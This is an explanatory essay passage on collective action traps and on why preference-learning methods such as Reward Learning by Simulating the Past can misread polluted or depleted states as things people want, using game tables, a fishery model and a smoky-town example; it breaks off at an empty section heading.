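# Collective action failures and the inference of preferences from the state of the world

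## How can a society end up in a state that nobody in it wants?

A collective action failure occurs when a group doesn't reach an outcome its members prefer because their individual incentives or expectations lead them to act against it. Examples include depleted fisheries, polluted air, traffic jams and arms races. Economists and political scientists have long studied how to prevent such failures. The failures also pose a problem for value learning, a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want. Some value-learning methods infer preferences from the world state, meaning the condition of the environment that a learner observes, on the assumption that people have already shaped it to their liking. This assumption is often correct, and a tidy garden is decent evidence that its owner likes tidy gardens. But an empty sea is much weaker evidence that fishers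 like empty seas, because each may have had an incentive to keep fishing even if they all preferred a stocked sea.

Social scientists made a similar assumption long before anyone wrote a learning algorithm. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) argued against the common belief that groups pursue their shared interests "much as single individuals" pursue their own. A single-agent reading explains a group's outcome as if one decision-maker had chosen it.

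### Preferences and choices

People have preferences about outcomes, but each person can choose only their own actions, and the outcome usually depends on what other people do as well. Suppose a commuter would much rather have everyone on buses and the roads clear than have everyone sitting in cars in a jam. She can only decide how she herself travels, and if the bus would sit in the same jam, she drives. Her driving is evidence that she prefers a car in traffic to a bus in traffic, but not that she prefers the jam to the clear road.

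*Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter in CORE Econ's economics textbook, uses traffic as one of its examples to introduce situations where people acting separately end up worse off than they could have been by acting together. Describing these situations exactly requires two concepts.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no participant gains by changing only their own choice. The mathematician John Nash set out the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). Such an outcome is stable against one person's change of mind, but it can still be terrible for everyone.

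An outcome is Pareto-dominated if some other feasible outcome is better for at least one participant and worse for none. A trap, here, is a Nash equilibrium that every participant ranks below the same feasible alternative.

### Two games with the same bad ending

Suppose Ana and Ben graze cattle on one pasture. Each can keep a small herd (restrain) or a large one (take). Each table cell gives Ana's payoff and then Ben's. The payoffs in the first table make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

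| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben restrains | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana takes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben restrains, Ana gets 4 by taking and 3 by restraining. If Ben takes, she gets 1 by taking and 0 by restraining. Taking is better for her either way, and Ben's position is the same, so both take and each gets 1. Neither can do better by restraining alone, because that yields 0. Yet both would prefer that they both restrain and get 3 each. Mutual taking is the only one of the four outcomes that is Pareto-dominated, which is a general feature of the game according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

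Now change the payoffs so that joint restraint is the best thing that can happen to either of them.

| Assurance game | Ben restrains | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana takes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ana now does better by restraining if Ben restrains (4 against 3), and still does better by taking if he takes (1 against 0). So the game has two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both take. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let p be the probability Ana assigns to Ben restraining. Restraining is worth 4p to her on average and taking is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so she restrains only if p is above one half. If each thinks the other is slightly more likely to take than to restrain, both take, even though each would have restrained if sure that the other would.

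The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 3p for restraining and 1 + 3p for taking. Taking is better by exactly 1 whatever Ana believes Ben will do, so even a promise from Ben that she fully trusts can't make restraining her better choice unless something also changes the payoffs.

Sen (1967) presented the two problems together in an article on optimum saving, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, calling them the "isolation paradox" and the "assurance problem". The pasture can end up equally bare under either table, so an observer cannot tell from the pasture alone which game the herders are in. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, the political theorist Taylor recalled that he had set out to question the widespread assumption that collective action problems are prisoner's dilemmas.

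People who face each other repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma can avoid the outcome that neither wants. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game one hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection (the game's usual name for taking). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash pointed out in comments on their draft that a repeated game is a different game. When the players do not know which round is the last, it can be an equilibrium for each to hold back until the other takes, and then to take in every later round. So the tables describe people who meet once, or who cannot respond to one another's past conduct.

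### The commons

In 1832 William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, asked why the cattle on England's common pastures were "puny and stunted" and the ground so bare, when the enclosed fields next door looked quite different. According to Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, he answered that a herder on the common keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but shares the damage with everyone else. This can explain the bare ground even if herders on the common cared as much about the grass as those on enclosed land.

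*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the argument famous with the example of herders who share a pasture. An extra animal is worth nearly +1 to its owner, while his share of the overgrazing it causes is only a fraction of −1. Suppose instead that the total damage is 3 and twenty herders share it equally. The owner then bears 0.15 of the damage and comes out 0.85 ahead, while the group loses 2. Every herder has the same incentive, so each keeps adding animals. Hardin describes pollution as the same problem in reverse, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A polluter's share of the harm from his waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. In both cases, the harm that falls on others is an externality.

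Hardin also remarked that nobody can tell from a photograph whether a man setting fire to grassland is harming others, because that depends on the whole system in which he acts. He was writing about moral judgement, but a world state is like a photograph, so the same difficulty arises when we use one to infer what people want.

The economist Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, had worked out a more exact version for fisheries fourteen years before Hardin. He came to it from fieldwork. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, describe the survey of Prince Edward Island's fishing industry that he carried out in 1951: landings had not risen in years, while the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially and their earnings were low. The model he built afterwards has four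 main equations:

- fish population: P = a − bL
- total catch: L = cEP
- total cost: C = qE
- net revenue: R = L − C

E is fishing effort, which you can picture as the number of boats, and a, b, c and q are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives L = acE / (1 + bcE), so the catch rises with effort, but each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before.

As a made-up example, let a = 1,000, b = 2.5, c = 0.004 and q = 1, with the catch measured by its value. With 100 boats, the fleet catches 200 and spends 100. The surplus of 100, which economists call the rent, is the largest the fleet can ever keep, and the fish population is 500. An outsider sees that each boat catches 2 and costs 1 to run, so she joins. Her boat also catches about 2, but the total catch rises by only about 1 because the existing boats would have caught the other half of her haul. Neither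 she nor the next entrant has a reason to count that loss, so boats keep arriving until the average catch per boat equals the cost of running one. That happens at 300 boats, when the fleet catches 300, spends 300 and keeps nothing, and the fish population has fallen to 250. The last boat to arrive costs 1 to run but adds only 0.25 to the total catch.

If each owner of those 300 boats fished a third as much, the fleet would be back at its best level of effort and every owner would be better off. No owner gains by cutting back alone. That makes the fishery a trap for its owners, and none of them needs to be greedy or short-sighted for it to close. (The equations describe only resting points. The biologist Milner Schaefer added the growth of the fish population over time three years later.)

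Gordon and Hardin differ somewhat on the cause. Karpoff (2021) criticises Hardin for tracing the problem to free will in a world of limited carrying capacity, whereas Gordon traced it to the absence of property rights over the fish. The difference affects which shared resources one should suspect. Bishop and a co-author complained that economists had confused common property, an old institution with a good record, with a system in which anyone may take anything. Elinor Ostrom later documented many commons that their users had governed successfully. So sharing a resource is not enough to show that people are trapped.

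The alternative everyone prefers may still involve using the resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on a natural reading of Hardin's pasture, the herders' total benefit is highest when they limit grazing but stop well short of ending it. They may all prefer an empty pasture to a ruined one, but a pasture with some cows on it is better than either.

### Why the size of the group matters

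Gordon's entrant ignores the harm she does because almost all of it falls on other people. Olson generalized this into a claim about group size. He considered collective goods, which a group cannot feasibly withhold from any member once one member has them. A member will pay for such a good alone if their share of the group's benefit is worth more than the whole cost. Olson writes this condition as F > C/V, where F is the fraction of the group's benefit that goes to the member, C is the cost and V is the benefit to the whole group.

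Suppose drainage works would cost 100 and bring a valley benefits of 1,000. If five farmers share the benefits equally, each gains 200, so any one of them would pay the full cost rather than go without. If fifty farmers share them equally, each gains only 20, so none will pay for the works alone, even though the valley would have a net gain of 900. Unequal groups do better, because a landowner who receives 15 per cent of the benefits gains 150 and will build the drains for everybody. Olson called this a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small. But the landowner will still build less than would be best for the valley, because he will stop when his own share of the benefit from a further improvement no longer covers its cost.

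Olson held that members of a large group will not act for their common good, even when they all agree on what it is and how to achieve it, unless someone compels them or rewards them separately for contributing. His best evidence is that states have to levy compulsory taxes even though they have patriotism, ideology and a common culture behind them.

The claim about group size has been disputed. The drainage example holds the total benefit at 1,000, so each additional farmer reduces everyone's share. Other goods can serve more people without reducing anyone's benefit. A flood warning costs about the same for fifty households as for five thousand, and the larger population is more likely to include a few people who value it enough to pay for it. *Paradox of Group Size*, a reply to Olson, argues on these grounds that a larger group may need fewer contributors. Fish and grass are different because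 what one person takes is no longer available to others. Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, distinguish such common-pool resources from public goods for this reason. A large number of users is therefore stronger evidence of a trap with a fishing ground than with a flood warning.

### What "nobody wants this" can mean

When people say that nobody wants smog, congestion or an arms race, they can mean three quite different things. For example, a village might have five people, each of whom now gets 10.

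- **Everyone would be better off elsewhere.** Another feasible arrangement gives each villager 11.
- **Most would be better off.** Another arrangement gives four villagers 12 and the fifth 5.
- **The gains elsewhere exceed the losses.** Another arrangement gives one villager 40 and the other four 8 each. The total rises from 50 to 72, and four people out of five are worse off.

Of the three claims, only the claim that everyone would be better off describes a trap, and only if the present state is also an equilibrium. This claim is the hardest to satisfy because every person must gain, but it requires the least measurement. An observer needs only each villager's own ranking to check it. Comparing total gains with total losses requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which rankings alone do not allow. If the villagers can make payments, a change that raises the total but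 leaves some people worse off can still be made to benefit everyone. The person who gets 40 could give 3 to each of the others, leaving herself 28 and each of them 11, and everyone would then be better off than they are now.

In fisheries policy, the claim that every fisher would gain if all fished less is easily confused with the claim that every fisher would gain from a smaller fleet, which can be false even when the first is true. The usual remedy for Gordon's problem is to limit the number of boats. Bromley objected in *Economic Efficiency in Common Property Natural Resource Use* that this advice is meant to raise the incomes of those who remain. A fisher loses if he has to leave and has no equally good work to go to.

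Anyone who calls a state of the world a trap also has to say for whom. Firms in a competitive market would all like a higher price, yet each expands its output until the price falls. Olson used this as his model of a group acting against its common interest. It is a trap for the firms, but their customers welcome the lower price. Olson noted that a tariff that rescued the firms would be a collective good for the industry and a burden on buyers.

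### Working backwards from what people do

A reward function is a numerical description of what an agent prefers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the program instead infers an agent's reward function from the agent's behaviour or its results. It works out what the agent would do under each of a range of candidate reward functions, and favours the candidates that make the observed evidence likely. One such method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, needs only a single observed state of the world.

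People make mistakes, so the learner also needs a model of how reliably they pursue what they want. The standard model is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones. The probability of choosing an option worth V is proportional to exp(βV), where β represents how consistent the person is. If the options are worth 3 and 1, someone with β = 1 picks the better one about 7.4 times as often as the other, while someone with β = 0 picks each equally often.

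These inferences all run from effects to causes, so they are vulnerable to confounds, meaning second causes that could have produced the same evidence. One village's pasture may be bare because its herders like large herds and don't mind bare ground. Another's may be bare because its herders long for green pasture but are stuck in the prisoner's dilemma above. A machine meant to serve them would need to distinguish the two cases, because the first village would want to be left alone and the second would welcome an enforceable limit on herds. Suppose that contented herders and trapped herders would each leave the pasture bare nine times out of ten. Then seeing a bare pasture should not change the odds a learner assigns to the two explanations.

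## How does a learner mistake such a state for a preference?

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) presents Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), a method for inferring preferences from a single world state, with household robots in mind. People leave many wishes out of their instructions, such as keeping the vases intact, because they are used to having those wishes satisfied. A robot told to go to a door will ignore whatever its instructions leave out, but it may be able to infer the wish about the vases from the state of the room. If someone has been walking around a fragile vase for a long time and it is still intact, she has probably been taking care not to break it.

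### The algorithm

RLSP assumes that one human, Alice, has acted in an environment for T time steps before the robot arrives. The robot sees only the final state, s₀. It knows the dynamics of the environment, meaning the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Its designers also give it a set of features, which are numbers describing a state, such as how many vases are broken or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Alice's reward for a state is a weighted sum of these features. The robot has to find the weights, written θ, and it does so in four steps:

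1. Guess a value of θ.
2. Work out how a Boltzmann-rational Alice with those weights would act in every state at every time step, counting the rewards she can expect later as well as the immediate one.
3. Take every past trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) that ends in s₀. Multiply Alice's action probabilities by the environment's transition probabilities along the way to get the probability of that trajectory. The sum over all of them is p(s₀ | θ), the probability that an Alice with these weights would have left the world as the robot found it.
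4. Adjust θ slightly in the direction that raises p(s₀ | θ), and go back to step 2 until there is nothing more to gain.

Shah and colleagues also put a Gaussian prior on the weights, which favours weights near zero unless the evidence supports other values. If each action has only one possible result, the robot makes the adjustment in step 4 by taking each possible past, adding up the features Alice passed through, and subtracting the features that the current θ predicts she would have passed through. It then averages these differences, counting the likelier pasts more heavily. A feature's weight goes up if Alice's past probably contained more of it than the current θ predicts.

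Suppose Alice crosses a room ten times, and each time she can walk through a vase or around it. The two routes are equally long, and breaking the vase would reduce her reward by w. With β = 1, she walks around it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)). If she doesn't care about the vase (w = 0), it survives all ten crossings about once in a thousand times. If w = 3, it survives all ten about 60% of the time. An intact vase is therefore roughly 600 times as likely if w = 3 as if w = 0.

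Indifference is usually hard for inverse reinforcement learning to rule out. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. If Alice cares about nothing, anything she does is optimal. RLSP can still reject indifference as an explanation for the intact vase because, in its model, an indifferent Alice acts at random and would probably have broken the vase. But this only works if she had plenty of chances to break it.

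### Vases, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. In each room the robot received a reward function that left out something Alice cared about. It then acted on the sum of that reward and the inferred one, using tuned weights. The researchers compared RLSP with following the given reward alone, penalising any change in the observed features, and relative reachability, which penalises actions that put other states out of reach.

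In the vase room, the robot has to reach a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, so the robot walked around the vase. It also gave carpets a small positive weight because Alice's likely routes crossed them. This spurious preference disappeared when the robot was not given Alice's starting point and considered every possible one.

Another room has a toy train that goes around its track whatever Alice does. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, because no preference of Alice's would help explain it. The method that penalises any change broke the train immediately to keep it in one place.

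RLSP receives no instruction in the apple room. The basket started empty and now holds two apples, and other apples are still on the trees. RLSP infers that Alice wants apples in the basket and continues harvesting them.

In the battery room, the train needs a new battery to keep running. There were two spare batteries at the start and now there is one, and the train is still going. RLSP's robot delivered the remaining battery even when its instruction mentioned only the door. But it also inferred that Alice doesn't want batteries around. Shah and colleagues explain that wanting fewer batteries and wanting a working train are nearly indistinguishable here, since Alice used up a battery to run the train. The mistake did no harm in this room, but it is a small version of the problem with smoke and empty seas, where a learner can mistake an unwanted consequence of getting something for part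 of what people wanted.

The last room contains a vase that is far from Alice's route and directly on the robot's. Alice would have left this vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gave it a weight near zero and the robot walked through it. When the robot considered every possible starting point for Alice, some of her likely routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

| Room | Instruction only | Penalise any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
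|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction mentions the train | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase, Alice's start known | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

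The results also depend on T, which is how long the robot thinks Alice has been acting. If T is too short, almost any preference could have produced her few actions, and the robot stays unsure. If T is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But the robot underestimates how much Alice wants things done. If she has collected only two apples in 100 time steps, it infers that she doesn't want apples very much. By the same reasoning, a learner will be surer that a city's people don't mind smoke if the city has been smoky for a century than if the smoke arrived last year.

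Shah and colleagues point out that the inferred reward is very likely to be highest at s₀, because the method assumes that Alice was pursuing her reward when she ended up there. A robot that followed only this reward would usually do nothing, which is a sensible default in a room that Alice has arranged to her liking.

### From rooms to simulated robots

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum with samples, using an algorithm called Deep RLSP. One neural network predicts which action led to the current state, and another predicts the state before that action. Alternating between them produces a plausible past, one step at a time. The algorithm then simulates forward from the start of that past, using the behaviour that the current θ predicts. It raises the weights of features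 more common in the backward simulation and lowers the weights of those more common in the forward one. Another network learns the features, so nobody has to write them by hand.

Deep RLSP behaved like the original method in the gridworlds. Lindner and colleagues also tried it on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained a robot to do something, took between one and fifty snapshots of it, and asked whether the algorithm could recover the behaviour from those. Given ten snapshots of a running "cheetah", it learned to run forward with a score of 6,917, against 13,236 for the robot in the snapshots. It also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single snapshot, though the result was rather unsteady. (The snapshots include the speeds of the joints, which makes this easier than it sounds.)

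They also tried a cruder method that ignores the past and rewards the robot for staying close to the average snapshot. It failed at balancing, but at running backward it scored 12,829 with ten snapshots, well above Deep RLSP's 7,917. So treating the observed state as good can work very well when the state is in fact good. It was good in these experiments because the snapshots came from a robot that had already learned the task. The gridworlds were also designed around an Alice who was pursuing her own reward. Both sets of tests therefore measure whether an algorithm can exploit an optimised state, but not how often the states people live in are optimised.

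Lindner and colleagues give an example in which the state is not optimised. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, so it's hard to tell from the room how clean he would like it to be. They also say that many people act at once in any realistic environment, and that their model ignores the constraints people impose on one another. They expect this to require new algorithms. Their simulated pasts are also at most ten steps long, which is shorter than the time a fishery takes to empty. They kept them short because errors in the backward models build up, and runs of up to thirty steps gave worse results.

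Lindner and Shah's (2021) blog post about the same work, *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, again lists the multi-agent setting as an open question, though mainly because the robot will differ from the humans who shaped the room. Later work addresses related problems. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses an agent's actions over time to infer its reward while it is still learning to act well. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) examines whether a household agent can infer someone's unstated preferences from their earlier behaviour, such as whether they like an apple washed or cut. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026) is closer to RLSP in what the robot observes. A small robot in a living room uses camera images and a language model to decide whether to clean, wait or return to its dock. These three projects deal with a single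 agent, the person an agent serves and a home, respectively, so they don't resolve the question about groups.

### One Alice for the whole planet

Rohin Shah lists the assumption of exactly one human among RLSP's limits, since there are billions of people and their preferences differ. Separately, he says that RLSP might infer that people don't care what the atmosphere is made of, or even that they want more carbon dioxide in it, a point he credits to Daniel Filan. He explains that evolution fitted people to their environment, so they can have strong preferences about things they never arranged. Shah and colleagues similarly note that people want oxygen in the air but did not put it there, so RLSP would not learn that they want it.

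Carbon dioxide differs from oxygen in that people have been adding to it. A learner that simulates the past would find that human activity raised the concentration. If it also assumes that all this activity was Alice's, it would conclude that she raised the concentration year after year when she could have stopped. Shah doesn't connect the carbon dioxide remark to the one-human assumption, but together they describe a polluted commons like those Hardin wrote about.

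A learner can make this mistake even in a town where everybody wants exactly the same thing. It doesn't require the differences in people's preferences that Shah mentions.

### A hundred households

Suppose 100 households each choose between a dirty fuel and a clean one. Burning the dirty fuel saves a household 10, but the smoke does harm d to every household in the town, including the one burning it. The true value of d is 1. If all of them burn it, each saves 10 and loses 100, ending at −90. If none did, each would be at 0. A household that switches alone gives up 10 and avoids only 1 of harm, which takes it from −90 to −99. So no household switches, even though all would be better off if everyone did.

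Suppose a learner sees the smoke, knows about the saving of 10, and wants to estimate d, how much people mind the smoke.

An RLSP-style learner models the town as if one person, Alice, controlled all 100 chimneys. She chose to light every fire, which gives each household 10 − 100d, when lighting none would have given each household 0. If she chooses well, 10 − 100d must be more than 0, so the learner infers that d is below 0.1. This inference would be sound if a single owner controlled all the houses and breathed the air. In the actual town, d is ten times that limit.

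A more careful learner might study one household and hold the other 99 fixed. Burning brings this household a benefit of 10 and harm of d, so the fact that it burns shows only that d is below 10. That inference is correct but not very informative, because the household would burn whether smoke were harmless or d were 9 and the smoky town left everyone at −890.

This second inference is much weaker in a larger town. With 100,000 households and d set to 0.001, the total harm to each household when everyone burns is still 100.

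| | 100 households | 100,000 households |
|---|---|---|
| True d | 1 | 0.001 |
| Each household's payoff when all burn | −90 | −90 |
| Each household's payoff when none burn | 0 | 0 |
| Inference from one imagined chooser | d below 0.1 | d below 0.0001 |
| Inference from one household, others fixed | d below 10 | d below 10 |

The single-chooser learner is wrong by the same factor as before. The learner that studies one household still infers that d is below 10, but 10 is now 10,000 times the true value. Allowing for human error doesn't help much. With β = 0.1, a household in the large town burns with probability 73.106 per cent if smoke is harmless and 73.104 per cent at the true d. Across the town, that changes the expected number of households that burn by about two, while chance alone typically moves the number by about 140. In practice, the designer's prior therefore determines what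 the learner concludes about smoke.

For any one household, the smoke from the other 99 is like the toy train, because it continues whatever the household does. The household's own chimney makes so little difference that what the household chooses reveals about as much as Alice's failure to break a vase she never went near. By contrast, the single-chooser learner wrongly treats all the smoke as something one person could have prevented.

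Choice set misspecification is reward-learning researchers' term for a wrong assumption about which options a person had, and it is the subject of the forum essay *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*. Here the learner assumes that someone could choose clean air for the whole town, when each household could choose only its own fuel.

### A wrong preference or no preference

Shah mentions that a learner might conclude that people don't care about the atmosphere or that they want more carbon dioxide in it. Both conclusions are mistakes, but only the second attributes to people a preference that nobody has. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives a rule of thumb for when RLSP infers a preference. Something that takes effort, such as keeping a vase intact, happens under few reward functions, so the learner has to suppose that Alice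 wanted it. But a vase gets dusty under most reward functions, because that takes no effort, so the dust gives the learner no reason to suppose that she cares either way.

By this rule, the learner should usually infer that people are indifferent to smoke, since nobody goes to any trouble to produce it. It is more likely to infer a false preference from an empty sea, because emptying the sea took many boats. The fishers wanted fish to sell, but as with the batteries, the learner may struggle to distinguish wanting the catch from wanting fewer fish in the sea.

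The result also depends on how much human error the learner assumes. Suppose the single-chooser learner compares two options for the town of 100, all burning or none burning, and values each at one household's payoff. It has a prior on d centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and it picks the most probable d. With β = 1, it picks about −0.003, which is close to indifference. With β = 0.1, it picks about −0.26, meaning that each smoking chimney does every household some good. At this higher error rate, Alice would choose the fires only 73 per cent of the time if the saving were her only reason, so the learner can explain her choice better by supposing that she also likes smoke.

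Suppose the town then considers banning the dirty fuel, which would leave each household better off by 100d − 10. The true figure is 90. A learner that inferred indifference puts it at −10 and advises against the ban. One that inferred a taste for smoke puts it at −36, and might also object to anyone fitting a filter. The learner that studied one household can infer only that d is below 10. If it assumes that smoke does no good, the ban could be worth anything from −10 to almost 990, so it should report its uncertainty and look for other evidence, such as a vote.

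Shah responds to such worries by arguing that nobody should build a machine to maximise the inferred reward. He argues that a learner can't do better than the humans it learns from unless it has a good model of their mistakes. Without one, it should mostly leave the world as it is. He hopes, more modestly, that a learner can prevent some bad outcomes by learning what not to do without asking people for more guidance.

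This answer deals with the most alarming possibility, a machine that sets out to make more smoke. It also suits vases, since leaving a vase alone keeps it whole. But it is less reassuring for the town, because leaving the smoky town as it is keeps everyone at −90. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe the same conflict on a smaller scale. If Alice's room is messy, the reward inferred from it won't favour cleaning, even when she has asked for cleaning. They say that ideally the robot would notice the conflict and ask her what to do. In the town, the robot would have to ask each household whether it wants everyone to give up dirty fuel, since a household will say yes to that but no if asked whether it wants to give up only its own.

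### Many people with shared background preferences

Shah and colleagues suggest an extension that involves more than one person. They would like to separate the task Alice happens to be doing, such as walking to the black door, from the background conditions she wants left alone, such as intact vases. They call these conditions the frame. One way to do this is to model the environment as the work of many humans who have different tasks but share the same frame. Whatever can't be explained by anyone's particular task would then belong to the frame, and the robot would follow its instructions while respecting the frame.

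Inferring preferences from the state of the world should work well for vases. If 100 people go about 100 different errands in a house, and any of them could have broken a vase, its survival is good evidence that they all want it intact.

In the town, one household may be baking, another drying laundry and a third heating a nursery, but there is smoke everywhere. A learner looking for what the households have in common could include the smoke in the frame, and so mistake a harm to all of them for a shared preference. In one way this would be worse than the original mistake, because the robot protects whatever is in the frame while it carries out other instructions.

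Shah and colleagues only sketch the extension, so whether this happens depends on how someone builds it. If the model treats each person as if that person alone had produced the final state, it repeats the single-chooser mistake 100 times. If it gives each household control of its own chimney and holds the others fixed, every household yields the same conclusion, that d is below 10, so combining all 100 is no better than using one.

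Adding human error to this second version can make things worse. Suppose the learner sees all 100 households burning. With β = 1, this evidence favours harmless smoke over the true d by less than 1 per cent. With β = 0.1, it favours harmless smoke by about 16 to 1, because the learner expects more households to make mistakes and takes their consistency as a sign that burning costs them nothing. (If the households really were that erratic, about 71 of them would burn at the true d. Seeing 71 would favour the truth, but only by about 1.1 to 1.)

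Modeling more people doesn't by itself correct the mistake. The learner would also need to represent how each household's situation depends on what the others do, which Lindner and colleagues say their model leaves out.

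## Can choices alone show whether a group is trapped or content?

Suppose the learner does account for how the households affect one another, using a strategic model in which each participant responds to the others and the outcome is their equilibrium. In the town of 100 households, it looks for values of d, the harm each chimney does to every household, at which no household would give up the saving of 10 by switching alone. Any d below 10 fits, which is also what the learner that studied one household found.

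It can then work out whether the households would rather all switch together, which is the case if d is above 0.1.

| Harm from each chimney (d) | Does each household burn? | Would everyone prefer that nobody burned? | The town is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Yes | No | content |
| Between 0.1 and 10 | Yes | Yes | trapped |
| Above 10 | No | Yes | clean |

(Content here means only that no other arrangement would be better for everybody.)

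With the strategic model, the learner no longer wrongly concludes that d must be below 0.1, but it still hasn't learned that the true value is 1. It keeps its prior beliefs about values below 10. If it began by treating every value from 0 to 20 as equally likely, it is now 99 per cent sure that the town is trapped. If it instead gave equal weight to each tenfold range from 0.001 to 10, it is only 50 per cent sure. Observing the households for another century won't bring the two estimates together, because perfectly rational households would burn just as reliably at d = 0.01 as at d = 1.

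### The part of a payoff that never affects a choice

The same thing happens on Ana and Ben's pasture if we start with the prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both take, and subtract 3 from each one's payoff whenever the other restrains.

| Contented herders | Ben restrains | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana restrains** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ana takes** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

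These herders like large herds and don't mind what the other does, so both taking is now the best outcome for each of them. But taking still gains Ana exactly 1 whatever Ben does, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. Allowing for mistakes doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because a Boltzmann-rational Ana's choice probabilities depend only on the difference in value between her options, and that difference hasn't changed.

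Ben's restraint is worth 3 to Ana in the prisoner's dilemma and nothing to her here. That value determines whether she is trapped, but an observer can't infer it from her choices. Ana can't control what Ben does, so the value of his restraint never affects what she chooses.

In the town example, let h be the harm a household suffers from its own chimney and H the harm from each neighbour's. The household burns if h is below 10, whatever H is, but the town is trapped only if h + 99H is above 10. The example helped the learner by using a single number, d, for both harms. That is a sensible assumption about smoke, but it comes from knowing how air moves, and no household's choice of fuel could have revealed it.

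### Watching people under every restriction

An observer could also restrict what people can do and see how they respond. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, studied an observer who can impose any such restriction. Each agent has a finite set of conceivable actions, and the observer sees which joint actions the agents select for every combination of allowed subsets. Ana and Ben have nine combinations, because each may be free to choose, able only to restrain, or able only to take.

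The observer doesn't see anyone's preferences. Sprumont calls the behaviour Nash-rationalizable if some preferences would make the selected joint actions exactly the Nash equilibria in each of these situations. He calls it Pareto-rationalizable if some preferences would make them exactly the Pareto optima, the outcomes for which no available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. Economists associate Pareto optima with cooperation, since people who could make binding agreements would have no reason to settle for anything worse.

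Sprumont proved that when two agents behave deterministically, making one definite joint choice in each situation, any behaviour that is Nash-rationalizable is also Pareto-rationalizable. For example, in all nine situations, Ana and Ben each take whenever they are free to. This fits equilibrium play with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and fits efficient play equally well with the contented herders' payoffs, under which the outcome with the most taking in each situation is at least as good for both of them as any other, and strictly better for at least one. So even an observer who could run every possible experiment on their choices could not tell whether they want the pasture to be bare.

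The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose Ana and Ben both like restraining together best, taking together second, and doing different things least. When both are free, they restrain. When one of them can only take, the other takes as well. Their choices are Pareto-rationalizable, since they always get the available outcome that both like best. They aren't Nash-rationalizable, because taking together would also be an equilibrium when both are free, and Sprumont requires the agents to select every equilibrium. Cooperation can therefore produce choices that his equilibrium model cannot explain. If a two-person trap has one definite outcome in each situation, however, contentment could always explain the same choices, so the choices alone cannot reveal the trap.

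Sprumont stated this theorem for two agents, but the smoky town example works without a more general version. Suppose the observer can forbid any household from burning, or force it to burn, in any combination, and every household that is free to burn does so. If smoke were harmless and each household cared only about its own saving, these choices would be the only efficient ones in every case. So no such experiment can rule out the explanation that nobody minds smoke, whether there are two households or 100,000.

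If the choices need only be efficient, and needn't include every efficient option, then any behaviour at all will pass, as Bossert and Sprumont (2002), in *Efficient and Non-Deteriorating Choice*, point out. Give Ana any ranking of the outcomes and give Ben the exact reverse. Every change that pleases one of them hurts the other, so nothing is Pareto-dominated. *On the testable implications of collective choice theories* (2000) already included a result of this kind for any number of agents. (Ben may be miserable in such a world, but he isn't in a trap that both of them would leave.)

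Bossert and Sprumont make efficiency testable by adding a second requirement, that nobody ends up worse off than at the status quo. Suppose a village that heats with wood switches to coal. Under their requirement, everyone must prefer coal to wood. If the village later switches from peat to wood while coal is still available, no preferences can make both decisions efficient, because everyone would have been happier with coal. This test could reveal that a group only appears to be cooperating. But an observer who uses it has to assume that no villager lost from the switch to coal, and that assumption is in dispute if households switched one by one and the village filled with smoke.

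### Less data, weaker tests

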